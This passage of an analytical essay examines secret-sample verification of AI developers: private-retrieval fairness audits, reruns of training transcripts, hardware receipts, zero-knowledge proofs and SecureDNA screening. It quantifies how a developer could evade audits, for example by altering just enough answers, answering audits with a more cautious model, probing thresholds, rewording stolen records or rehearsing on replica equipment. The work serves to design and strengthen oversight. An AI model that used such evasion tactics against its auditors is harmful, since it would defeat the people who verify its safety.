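3. The inspector picks 400 applications at random and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, so the developer doesn't learn which 400 it chose.
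4. The inspector calculates the gap among those 400 and compares it with the tolerance.

The 400 include a few check questions. The inspector already knows how the real system would answer these, perhaps from asking the public version, so it catches any change the developer makes to those answers.

In a simple example of private information retrieval, the developer arranges its answers in a table with 45 rows and 45 columns, and the inspector wants one from column 7. The inspector writes a list of 45 numbers, with a 1 in seventh place and 0 everywhere else, and encrypts each number separately. The encryption lets the developer multiply the encrypted numbers by its own and add up the results without decrypting anything. In each row, the developer multiplies every answer by the encrypted number for that column and adds the products. All columns except the seventh contribute 0, so each total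 is an encrypted copy of that row's answer in column 7. The inspector decrypts the totals and reads the one for the row it wants.

The developer has to process the whole table every time. Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023) explain in *One Server for the Price of Two* that skipping a record would show that nobody had asked for it. Their version, SimplePIR, does most of the work in advance and processes about 10 gigabytes per second on one processor core. The user first has to download a "hint" about the database, which is 121 megabytes for a one-gigabyte database. They designed SimplePIR partly for web browsers, which could use it to check a website's security certificate without revealing which site someone had visited.

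SimplePIR assumes that the server follows the rules. A dishonest server could corrupt one record and watch whether the user complains, which would suggest that the user had asked for that record. *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) prevents this by making the server commit to a single database before the first query. The user can then reject any reply that doesn't match the commitment. The preparation took roughly 100 seconds for a four-gigabyte database and 200 seconds for an eight-gigabyte one.

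R²esPIR uses this scheme, and retrieval is fast. Godinot and colleagues measured 1.09 milliseconds per query for a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. A query took 117 milliseconds at one gibibyte and 3.6 seconds at eight gibibytes. Fetching 400 answers from the smallest database would take less than half a second. The developer runs its model normally on its own computers, so the protocol avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to run a model under encryption.

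### How many answers a developer has to change

Suppose first that the developer knows the 400 questions, with 200 from each group, and that its gap is 0.01 above the tolerance. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes are enough. In general, the developer needs at least

(|d| − ε) · n_min

changes, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample.

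Now suppose the inspector has k check questions, and let q be the chance that the developer fails to recognise one. If the developer changes m of the n answers, the inspector catches it with probability

1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ.

With five check questions and q = 0.8, two changes in 400 give a probability of about 2%.

In R²esPIR, the developer has to decide what to change before the inspector draws the sample. The random 400 may show a larger gap than the full list, so the developer needs a safety margin. Theorem 1 gives a number of changes that ensures a pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

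(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) · N_min.

Here d is the gap on the full list and N_min is the size of that list's smaller group. With 1,000 people in each group and a 95% chance of passing, the square root is about 0.209, and the formula gives 220 changes. Five check questions would catch these about 37% of the time. Hiding the sample appears to raise the number of changes from 2 to 220, and the chance of detection from 2% to 37%.

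Godinot and colleagues conclude that the protocol forces a cheating developer to make many more changes. But the number in Theorem 1 is enough to pass reliably, and a developer may pass with far fewer. Ten changes would bring the gap on the full list down to the tolerance. The sample's gap would then fall above or below the tolerance about equally often, so the developer would pass roughly half the time. Ten changes in 2,000 are the same proportion as two in 400, so the five check questions would still detect the cheating only 2% of the time.

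A longer list wouldn't help with this, because with 20,000 applications the developer would need to change 100 answers, which is again 0.5%. Making more changes isn't much harder, since a computer can alter 100 answers as easily as ten. The developer has more reason to worry about failing or altering the answer to a check question. To have an even chance of catching ten changes among 2,000 applications, the inspector would need about 170 check questions.

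Even a developer that insists on a 95% chance of passing needs fewer than 220 changes. The theorem's bound is cautious because it ignores how much of the list the inspector samples. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives 198. A normal approximation gives about 84 if answers are split about evenly between yes and no. Five check questions would catch that many changes about 16% of the time. The protocol therefore makes reliable cheating riskier, but by less than a reader would conclude from the headline numbers.

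The formula also requires a tolerance of at least 0.209, or about 21 percentage points, because a developer can't reduce a gap below zero. With a stricter tolerance, the noise in a sample of 400 causes many wrong results. Suppose the tolerance is five points and answers are again evenly split. A developer with no gap on the full list would fail about 26% of the time. One with a six-point gap would pass about 40% of the time without cheating, and the ten changes would raise that only to about 49%.

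### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit card customers, criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, used to predict reoffending) and Twitter posts (HateDay, used to detect hate speech). In every case, the inspector sampled half of the list. The researchers set the tolerance at half the model's true gap and gave the developer a target of passing 80% of the time.

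| Dataset and grouping | True gap (points) | Changes if sample is known | Changes if sample is hidden | Caught by 50 check questions, known → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% → 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 27 | 107 | 15% → 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 8% → 15% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 34 | 134 | 18% → 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% → 68% |
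| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% → 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

Hiding the sample roughly doubles the chance of detection in most rows, but this follows from how the comparison is set up. In all seven cases, the safety margin in Theorem 1 is larger than the tolerance, so the developer can't reach the formula's target. The researchers instead counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap, whereas a developer that knows the sample removes only half of it. Removing twice as much takes twice the proportion of changes, so the check questions are about twice as likely to detect cheating.

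A developer wouldn't need to go that far. In the COMPAS race example, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would let it pass 80% of the time, even if yes and no answers were evenly split, which is the noisiest case. Fifty check questions would detect those changes about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a known sample and the reported 90% for a hidden one.

The protocol depends heavily on the size of the groups. In HateDay, the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the list, so each changed answer in that group has a large effect on its rate. The researchers recommend sampling the groups more evenly. They also suggest having the developer answer for the smallest group first, which might force it to make its remaining changes in the larger group, where each change affects the rate less.

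### What retrieval adds to a commitment

An inspector could get most of this protection without private retrieval. The developer would commit separately to each of its 2,000 answers, and the inspector would then openly name 400 for it to reveal. This applies the commit-sample-prove procedure to answers instead of a model. Because the developer would commit to its answers before learning which ones the inspector would pick, its chances of passing and of getting caught would be the same as in R²esPIR.

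Private retrieval keeps the inspector's check questions secret even after the audit, so the inspector can reuse them. The developer also doesn't know which of its answers the inspector has on file. This matters if the developer plans to change its system later, because anyone who repeats an audited question could notice a different answer. A careful developer therefore has to preserve every answer the inspector might hold.

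Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves in the worst case. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers in two equal groups and approves half of each. To create the largest possible gap, it would approve the 2,500 people it had rejected in one group and reject the 2,500 it had approved in the other. If it knows which 400 decisions the inspector checked, it has to preserve only those. The gap can then rise to at least

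(5,000 − 400)/5,000 = 92 percentage points,

even if the inspector chose the 400 as well as possible. If the bank has to preserve all 2,000 answers on a list, the figure falls to 60 points. Few banks would go to such extremes, and the ordinary models that Verma and colleagues tested allowed less manipulation than the theory. But the example shows that hiding 400 questions among 2,000 can restrain a developer about as much as auditing all 2,000.

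The retrieval protects the developer less than its designers suggest. Godinot and colleagues write that the inspector learns no more than in an ordinary audit of the same size. But private retrieval is designed to protect whoever asks for a record, and it gives the database's owner no such guarantee. Each reply decrypts to a whole column, which holds 45 answers in the example. With a table this small, the inspector doesn't need the replies, because the hint supplies about a thousand equations for the 45 unknown answers in each row, and ordinary algebra recovers the entire table. De Castro and Lee left out the zero-knowledge property because their application didn't need it. If a developer wants to keep the other 1,600 answers secret, separate commitments would work better.

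### The developer still knows the list

R²esPIR hides which questions count, but the developer sees all 2,000 candidates. The developer could store fair answers to those and treat all other customers as before, much like the model in Lemma 1 that was right on the test and wrong everywhere else. The audit would then be weak evidence of how the system treats them, however well the inspector hid its sample. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and want the list to be large and representative of the people the system serves.

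For a bank, the list could be last year's loan applications. The bank has already sent its decisions to the applicants, so it can't change a decision without contradicting a letter that an applicant holds. The inspector could ask a few hundred randomly chosen applicants for their letters and use them as check questions, as long as the bank didn't know which applicants had replied.

Check questions work better when the inspector knows what the deployed system actually decided, right or wrong, than when the inspector knows the correct answer. The COMPAS models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so even an honest developer's answers would differ from the known outcomes in about a third of cases, and a wrong answer would not be evidence of cheating.

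If inspectors can obtain many such answers, they may not need the rest of the protocol. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) assumes that inspectors' questions look just like those of ordinary users. The developer then can't tell which questions belong to the audit, so it can't prepare special answers for them. Since one inspector rarely has enough realistic questions, several inspectors each ask their own and share only the counts of positive answers in each group.

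This lets an inspector that secretly works for the developer cheat by inventing its counts. In one simulation, a language model judged whether online comments were toxic, with a true gap of 22.8 points between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims. Two dishonest inspectors among 22 were enough to make the model look fair. Biswas and colleagues respond by collecting the counts in rounds and giving less weight to inspectors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the inspectors were dishonest. But the researchers assume that the developer can't recognise the questions, which is more plausible for short comments than for a sudden run of questions about nerve agents.

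### From yes-or-no answers to long texts

Retrieving long answers would be easy. The performance of De Castro and Lee's scheme depends mainly on the total size of the database and hardly at all on the length of each entry. If a chatbot wrote 4,000 characters in reply to each of 12,000 prompts, the number in AILuminate's hidden set, the answers would take up about 48 megabytes. Godinot and colleagues measured 28 milliseconds per query for a larger, 128-mebibyte database.

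The developer has to read every prompt to answer it. This may be harmless in a fairness audit, because loan applications don't reveal how to pass. But in a safety test, the prompts are often what the inspector most wants to protect. The developer could train its next model on all 12,000 without needing to know which ones counted. Mixing 400 secret prompts with 11,600 public ones wouldn't hide them either, since the developer could remove the public ones. Running the model on encrypted prompts would remove the need for a shared list, but would bring back the slow computation that R²esPIR was designed to avoid.

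Counting changed answers also stops making sense in a chatbot safety test. A developer that wants a bank's gap to fall just inside the tolerance has a reason to change as few decisions as possible. A chatbot's developer could instead answer the whole list with a more cautious model than the one it sells. Every text might then differ from what a customer would get, and the developer wouldn't have to choose which answers to change.

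A cheat like that is hard to catch with check questions because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. An inspector who gets two different answers can't tell whether the developer switched models or the same model produced different wording. The inspector could turn off the randomness where the developer allows this, or grade both sets of answers and compare the failure rates. If the public chatbot fails 5% of the time and the audited answers fail 1% of the time, the inspector would need about 280 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 280 answers from the public chatbot would also directly test the safety of the product that customers use.

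## Checking a training run without announcing what is checked

A developer can commit to a whole training run before an inspector picks what to examine, just as the bank could commit to its loan decisions. Rules about training need this kind of check because inspectors can learn little from a finished model about how its developer made it. Testing the model's answers won't show how much computing power the developer used to train it, and can't reliably show whether it was trained on stolen medical records.

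The developer commits to a training transcript, a record detailed enough for somebody else to repeat any part of the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, includes three things in it: the training data in the order the model received them, the settings (such as the code and the random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices), and the checkpoints saved along the way. To check a segment, the stretch between two checkpoints, an inspector loads the weights from the start of the segment, trains on the listed data with the listed settings, and gets new weights W′. If the transcript is honest, W′ should be close to W, the checkpoint the developer reported for the end of the segment:

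‖W′ − W‖ < ε.

The two may not match exactly, because small rounding differences between chips build up over many steps. The tolerance ε allows for this. Rerunning every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so the inspector can rerun only a sample.

### The order of moves

Shavit's procedure has four steps:

1. The developer trains the model, keeps the transcript and sends the inspector a fingerprint of every checkpoint, setting and piece of data.
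2. The inspector picks the segments to rerun.
3. The developer delivers the originals for those segments to a neutral cluster, a group of AI chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage.
4. The cluster confirms that the originals match the fingerprints, reruns the segments and reports only whether they passed.

The developer learns which segments the inspector chose at step 3, because it has to deliver them. By then it can't change them, and knowing them won't help with the next run, because the inspector chooses again for each run.

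Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, of which the developer has falsified 10, and the inspector reruns 100 at random. One falsified segment escapes the sample with probability 900/1,000. Given that, another escapes with probability 899/999, and so on, so the chance that all ten escape is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.347.

If a developer falsifies ten of the 1,000 segments in a training run and an inspector checks 100 at random, the inspector catches the developer about 65% of the time. But if the developer knows beforehand which 100 segments will be checked, it can falsify ten of the other 900, and the inspector never catches it.

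Knowing only some of the segments to be checked also helps a developer. Suppose the inspector always reruns the 80 segments in which the weights changed most and picks only the other 20 at random. A developer that can predict the 80 will put its ten falsified segments among the remaining 920, and the chance of detection drops to about 20%.

The timing of checks must also stay secret. In Shavit's design, chips store fingerprints of the weights in their memory, so that a developer can't leave a whole training run out of its records. They do this at random moments, because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The inspector then examines randomly chosen chips. Shavit estimates that 771 chip inspections a year at a company with 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

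Everything about these checks can be public except the random choice. Both sides can read the rules, examine the cluster's software and work out the odds. This doesn't help a developer cheat as long as the choice of segments and moments stays secret until the developer has committed. If the developer worries that the inspector will pick segments to learn trade secrets, the two sides can draw the sample jointly. Each side commits to a random number, both open their commitments, and the sum of the numbers determines the segments. Neither side can steer the result, provided that refusing to open a commitment counts as failing the inspection.

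Shavit would also keep some of the methods secret. Nobody has yet proved that any affordable way of checking transcripts catches every forgery, so inspectors could develop tests that developers don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. But a secret method loses much of its value once a developer works out how the inspector caught it, whereas an inspector can make a new random choice every time.

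Arms control has a precedent for inspection that doesn't depend on a secret method. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. The inspector compares it with a warhead already known to be real by passing neutrons through each one into a set of detectors that count them. Before the measurement, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the complement of the counts it expects, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector up to the same total and the inspector sees a blank image. After the detectors are preloaded, the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead. A host with a fake could preload one set to match it, but half the time that set would end up behind the real warhead and spoil the image. After five independent rounds, the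 host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

### What a rerun can and can't catch

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested checks of this kind on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, whose training run they divided into 18 segments. Their inspector sees the whole transcript and reruns segments on its own hardware, so the developer need not learn which segments the inspector chose. However, the developer has to trust the inspector with its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues leave the use of a neutral cluster to future work.

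The developer makes its first commitment before training starts. It computes the random seed from fingerprints of the entire dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, a developer could finish a forbidden run and then construct an innocent-looking transcript that leads to the same weights, for instance by pretending to have started very close to them. Under this rule, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

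Choi and colleagues also found a test that is much cheaper than rerunning. A language model does unusually well for a while on text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where a lower loss means a better prediction. This number tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. If the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped much of the data it declared, the jump is missing or too small. The inspector can test a random 1% of the data in every segment for about 1.3% of the cost of the original training. The developer can know exactly how the test works, because it can't tell which 1% the inspector will pick.

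Rerunning a training segment can reveal undeclared data, which the memorisation test can't find because the inspector doesn't know what text to test. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the rerun ended noticeably far from the reported checkpoint. The inspector still has to choose the right segment. An unusually large change in the weights is a useful clue, but a developer that knows this can make the change look normal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds in undeclared data. The protocol therefore reruns some random segments along with the suspicious ones.

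The researchers acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations. This is a serious limitation for the medical records case. Each segment in the experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% of added code was about 25 million tokens. A thousand medical records of 500 tokens each would total 500,000 tokens, or 0.1% of one segment. If the developer put them all in one of 1,000 segments, an inspector that reran 100 segments would miss that one 90% of the time. If the developer spread them over the whole run, the inspector would certainly rerun affected segments, but the effect on each would probably be too small to distinguish from rounding noise.

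### Three later designs

*Training Witnesses* checks single training steps instead of long segments, so less rounding noise accumulates. Software on the developer's machine records fingerprints of the weights before and after each step, along with the data. It then computes a random-looking number from the finished record and replays the step if the number falls below a set limit. In the main experiments it replayed 1% of steps. No inspector chooses which steps to replay, and the developer learns whether a step was selected only after its record is final, though almost immediately after.

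Replaying a random 1% of training steps catches sustained cheating much more reliably than brief cheating. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one of 10 false steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 300 false steps, it is about 95%. A developer might also restart the run until the draw missed its false steps, so the protocol gives each run a single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

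The draw also depends on a secret key that changes after every use. In the practical version, the key sits inside a deliberately scrambled program on the developer's own computer, and the designers assume that the developer can't extract it. This is a strong assumption when the developer is a large AI company with complete control of the machine. A developer that got the key could calculate each draw in advance and falsify only the steps that wouldn't be checked. The system also slowed the training of a model with two billion weights by up to 19%.

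*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the record-keeping in hardware. In this design, called FlexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. This processor issues signed receipts for the chip's work, including fingerprints of the training data. Other processors can combine the receipts, so that an inspector might learn only that a run stayed below a limit on computing power. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key.

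The design of a FlexHEG device would be open source, so a developer would know in advance how the device checks a claim. The content of a test could still be kept secret from the developer, with both sides learning only the result. The device could also enforce a rule, for example by testing a model regularly during training and stopping the run if the model scores too high. But the developer would then learn the result of every test, and could find the threshold by binary search, adjusting the model between tests. An inspector could reduce this leak by having results reported only at the end of the run, but then the device could not stop a dangerous run midway.

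*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a 2026 design for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Devices on the network cables copy all traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and send fingerprints of it to the inspector, while the developer stores the full traffic. Later, the inspector picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the developer has to deliver the matching data to an isolated set of computers in the developer's own building.

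The design uses at least three small clusters that all do the same work, because Cankaya doubts that two hostile governments could agree on a single neutral one. The developer trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. The clusters release a result only if they all produce the same one. If a cluster hands the heavy calculation to a faster machine that nobody fully trusts, it withholds the answer the developer reported, so the machine has to do the calculation instead of copying that answer.

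The developer learns which records the inspector chose when the request arrives. It can presumably read the screening program as well, because its own cluster has to run it. But it can't know what programs the inspector will write in later years and run on the stored records, and a developer that cheats today has to fool those too. This requires somebody to keep the original data for years, which is expensive at the scale of a large data centre.

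The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of false records they are willing to miss, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Cankaya calculates that if 300 checks find no false records, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and the inspector's test

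Zero-knowledge proofs don't make this hardware unnecessary, because they protect only the developer's secrets. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a proof works for a benchmark. The developer runs its model on a test question x, gets an answer y, and then computes a proof that a model whose weights have a given fingerprint turns x into y.

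The developer can't compute the proof without the test input x, because the proof covers every operation the model performs on it. South and colleagues therefore treat the test inputs and the choice of benchmark as public. Their system can hide the model's individual answers by combining them into one accuracy score, but this again protects the developer.

The same problem arises in audits of training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) has the developer publish commitments to its dataset and model, along with a proof that training on the dataset produced the model. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data, and the developer runs it and proves the result correct. Because the developer runs the calculation, an auditor who requests a search for a thousand stolen records has to tell the developer what to search for.

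There are three ways around this. The simplest is to reveal the test only after the developer has committed. This works for a random choice of segments, but not for a list of banned datasets that the inspector wants to reuse.

Alternatively, the two sides can compute the result jointly, using secure multi-party computation. Judging by the timings in *TRUCE*, this would be far too slow to rerun a large model's training.

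The remaining option is a neutral cluster, or an enclave if both sides trust the chip. It runs at nearly normal speed and can keep both secrets, but the parties have to agree on who builds and guards it.

Proofs are also slow, although they are getting faster. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, for one proof about a tiny language model with 250,000 weights. Checking it took under three seconds. Cankaya cites a more specialised system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens correctly. With random sampling, this may already be fast enough to be useful. In Cankaya's example, a developer with 200,000 GPUs sets aside 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If no proof failed that day, the inspector could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The developer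 would learn which requests the inspector had chosen, but only after committing to all of them.

### Searching for a banned dataset

Suppose the inspector has a list of 1,000 stolen medical records and wants to know, without revealing the list, whether any are among the one billion training documents a developer has committed to.

A random sample is poorly suited to this search. If all 1,000 records are in the data, a sample of a million documents will contain at least one of them about 63% of the time. If only 100 are there, the chance is under 10%. Sampling works well for checking whether a transcript is mostly honest, but reliably finding a small banned collection takes a search of all the data.

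The inspector could send the developer a fingerprint of each stolen record. However, a developer that has the records can fingerprint its own files, find the matches and see exactly which collection the inspector is looking for. A developer without them learns little beyond the length of the list.

The inspector can avoid this by doing the comparison itself. In Shavit's procedure, the developer already sends the inspector fingerprints of all its training data. If these are plain fingerprints, the inspector can compare them with its list on its own computers without the developer learning what it searched for. The website accompanying *Training Witnesses* similarly compares fingerprints from the training log with a central collection of known texts. The developer loses some privacy, because anyone holding the fingerprints can test whether it trained on a given document, such as a competitor's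 licensed book. The developer could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each fingerprint, but that would also defeat the inspector's search.

**Private set intersection.** This cryptographic method finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one common version, both sides turn each record into a number h by the same public rule. The inspector picks a secret number a, and the developer picks a secret number b. The inspector sends hᵃ for each banned record, and the developer raises it to the power b and sends it back. The developer also sends hᵇ for each of its training documents, which the inspector raises to the power a. Since

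(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ,

a banned record and an identical training document end up as the same number. The arithmetic takes place in a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards to h or to the secret powers.

The developer learns only how many records are on the inspector's list, while the inspector learns which of those records the developer has and how many documents the developer trained on. At 32 bytes per number, a billion documents produce a manageable 32 gigabytes. But the basic method doesn't stop the developer from leaving the stolen records out of its side of the calculation, so the developer would also have to prove, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof, that its numbers came from the data it committed to. It can do this without seeing the inspector's list.

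**Altered copies.** All these methods look for exact matches. If the fingerprint covers a whole document, changing one character is enough to avoid a match. *Training Witnesses* instead fingerprints every run of L consecutive tokens, so a document can match even if the developer has changed part of it. But L has to be fixed before training. If L is 50, a developer can avoid every match by changing one token in every 50, which is only four changes in a 200-token medical record. A smaller L would force the developer to make more changes, but it would also produce matches on ordinary phrases that appear in thousands of unrelated documents.

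A neutral cluster could search for altered copies, because it would have the actual text from both sides. It could look for passages that share most of their words, or use a language model to recognise paraphrases and translations. The cluster would release only a verdict, or a count of the records it found. But the developer would have to load all of its training data onto the cluster and trust the cluster with it.

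The developer would want to read the search program before agreeing to this, and the inspector could allow it, since the list of stolen records is data, separate from the program. But hiding the list wouldn't be enough. Even without knowing what is on it, a developer that has the stolen collection can run the program privately to compare its reworded records with the originals, and keep rewording until the program no longer finds a match.

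The inspector can make this harder by choosing some of the program's settings only after the developer has committed, such as the length of the passages, the degree of similarity that counts as a match and the language model that makes the comparison. The developer would then have to reword the records thoroughly enough to pass under every likely combination of settings. At some point the rewording would destroy most of what made the records worth stealing, although a developer that wanted only the medical facts could probably keep those.

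Petrie and colleagues mention a different approach that needs no secret list at the time of the search. The developer proves that all of its training data came from known, previously audited datasets. A stolen collection fails this check because it isn't on the approved list, which can be public. However, somebody still has to look for stolen records in each dataset during the earlier audits. Developers also use large amounts of new, private and machine-generated text, and auditing all of it beforehand would be a huge job.

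These searches cover only the declared data, so the inspector still needs reruns, but small additions can disappear in their rounding noise. Cankaya argues that a rerun can reproduce the original arithmetic bit for bit if the developer records details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The demonstration so far covers running a small model, not training a large one. If the method also works for training, the inspector could set the tolerance ε to zero, and even a single undeclared record would change the result of any segment that contained it.

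### Rehearsals and false alarms

If a verification method is public, a developer can practise defeating it. Cankaya points out that a government could build a copy of the inspection equipment, test attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that worked reliably. Copying the equipment is easier if the design uses ordinary commercial parts, as Cankaya's mostly does. With FlexHEG, a developer could practise opening the enclosures of spare chips, which is one reason to combine the hardware with physical inspections.

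A rehearsal can't reveal which segments the inspector will pick. It can reveal how to make a falsified segment that passes a rerun. Let r be the chance that a rerun exposes a falsified segment. With 10 falsified segments out of 1,000 and 100 reruns, the chance of detection is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.1r)¹⁰.

If r is 1, the chance of detection is the 65% from before. If practice on a replica lowers r to 0.1, the chance falls to about 10%, and if r reaches zero, even rerunning every segment would find nothing. A secret choice of segments is therefore only as useful as the test the inspector applies to them. A developer can't include secret methods in its replica, which is the best argument for Shavit's collection of them. Inspectors can also invite outside researchers to attack the public parts of the system first, so that a cheating developer has to find a weakness everyone else missed.

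False alarms can also help a developer hide falsified segments. An honest segment may fail a rerun because of a faulty chip, a software bug or a badly chosen tolerance. If this happens often, the inspector will start to treat failures as routine. If 1% of honest segments fail, an inspector that reruns 100 segments from an honest developer will see one failure on average. To avoid constant disputes, it might investigate only when four or more segments fail, which would happen to an honest developer about 2% of the time. But a developer with ten falsified segments would then trigger an investigation only about 13% of the time, instead of 65%.

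The developer also learns from how the inspector handles each alarm. Explaining why a segment failed reveals what the check responds to, and dropping the matter reveals how large a discrepancy the inspector will tolerate. A developer could also cause harmless errors on purpose, so that the inspector comes to accept a high failure rate before any real cheating begins.

An inspector can resolve most of these alarms by rerunning the failed segment several times, as Choi and colleagues suggest. If the reruns agree closely with each other but not with the reported checkpoint, rounding noise is an unlikely explanation. Rerunning takes more computing time but reveals nothing new to the developer. Before the agreement takes effect, the two sides should also measure together how often honest training fails the check, using a run that both have watched from the start, so that the developer can't inflate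 that rate later.

Cankaya would have the developer and the inspector agree in advance on how to investigate a failure, with more disclosure at each stage until they can attribute it to an error or to cheating. The proposal would also set a limit on faults in the checking equipment, to protect the developer. An inspector who controls a device could make it fail when the developer's data contains something interesting, and each such failure would give the inspector one bit of information that the developer never agreed to release.

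## DNA synthesis screening with a secret list of hazards

Companies that make DNA to order already have a working system for checking private data against a secret list. A customer sends a DNA sequence, and the company makes the molecule. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, so many companies first compare orders with a list of hazards. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation has run since late 2022, makes this comparison without revealing the order to the list's keeper or the list to the company.

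Customers want their orders kept secret because a new sequence may be a trade secret. The list must be secret because it includes altered versions of known hazards, and anyone who could read it would also see which versions are missing. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, add that governments may one day want to screen for new threats without publicly acknowledging them. Gretton (2022), in *Platforms for Biological Control*, looked at six other screening systems and found no mention of protecting the list in any of them.

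### How the list is made

Curators cut each hazardous sequence into overlapping windows of a fixed length. With 42-letter windows, the first covers letters 1 to 42, the second letters 2 to 43, and so on. Call this set β. For some windows, they add altered versions that computer models predict would still work, up to 10 million of them. These form the set β′. Finally, the curators remove every window that also occurs in α, the set of windows from known harmless sequences. The list is what remains:

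(β ∪ β′) ∖ α.

SecureDNA looks only for exact matches to this list, so its decisions can be automated. Older software looks for similarity, which produces many false alarms that human experts have to review.

### Matching with a key that nobody holds

Ordinary fingerprints wouldn't hide windows this short. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 letters, the shortest length SecureDNA checks, and a powerful computer could fingerprint them all and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key k into every fingerprint:

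1. The company's software cuts the order into windows and turns each into a number h by a public rule.
2. It picks a random number r and sends hʳ to three key servers. This step is called blinding, because without r the servers can't tell which window they have received.
3. Each server raises the blinded number to a power that depends on its share of the key, and returns the result.
4. The software multiplies the three results, which gives hʳᵏ, and then removes r to get hᵏ.
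5. It sends hᵏ to a database of hazards transformed with the same key, and the database replies whether it has a match.

There are five key servers, and any three are enough. The key is split using the fact that three points determine a parabola but two don't. Suppose the key is 7 and the parabola is 7 + x + 2x². Servers 1, 2 and 3 hold its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 17 and 28. The key is the height at x = 0, and a standard formula recovers it:

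3 × 10 − 3 × 17 + 28 = 7.

The servers never add these numbers up. The first raises the blinded number to the power 30, the second to the power −51 and the third to the power 28. Multiplying the results adds the exponents, so the software gets h⁷ʳ although no computer ever held the 7. (The real numbers are enormous and the arithmetic wraps around, so two shares reveal nothing.)

The system changes its key every week or two. A thief would have to break into three servers before the key changed, but could then work out both the orders and the list.

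### What each party learns

The key servers can count the windows a company submits but cannot read them. They also limit the number, which stops anyone from testing guesses in bulk. The database can determine the length of the order, whether a window has come up before, and which of its entries matched. The company, which already has the order, receives the verdict and a signed, dated statement that it screened the order against a particular version of the list.

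A customer learns a good deal from a refusal. If the order matches a publicly known hazard, the company can show which part matched and what it matched. This helps an honest customer sort out a mistake or apply for permission. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, every hazard on the list was then public. The designers hoped to add hazards later that would be known only to the researcher who reported them and one curator.

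When a hazard is undisclosed, a customer could infer from even a bare refusal that somebody considers the sequence dangerous. Gretton describes a partial remedy in which the list includes an undisclosed share of decoys, harmless sequences that look plausibly worrying, so a match doesn't prove that the customer has found a real hazard.

Verdicts also leak information over many orders, as they do in any reusable test. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, treat this as an inherent limit of the design. In response, the project caps and monitors queries and regularly chooses new altered versions for the list, so that knowledge of the old ones goes out of date. Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in how the system enforced its query limits, which the project fixed in version 1.1.0.

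SecureDNA's team told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues disagreed and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list could be public. The two positions are closer than they sound, because anyone can look up which viruses are regulated, and the secrets worth protecting are the choice of altered versions and the few hazards not yet widely known.

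### Why the choice of windows is random

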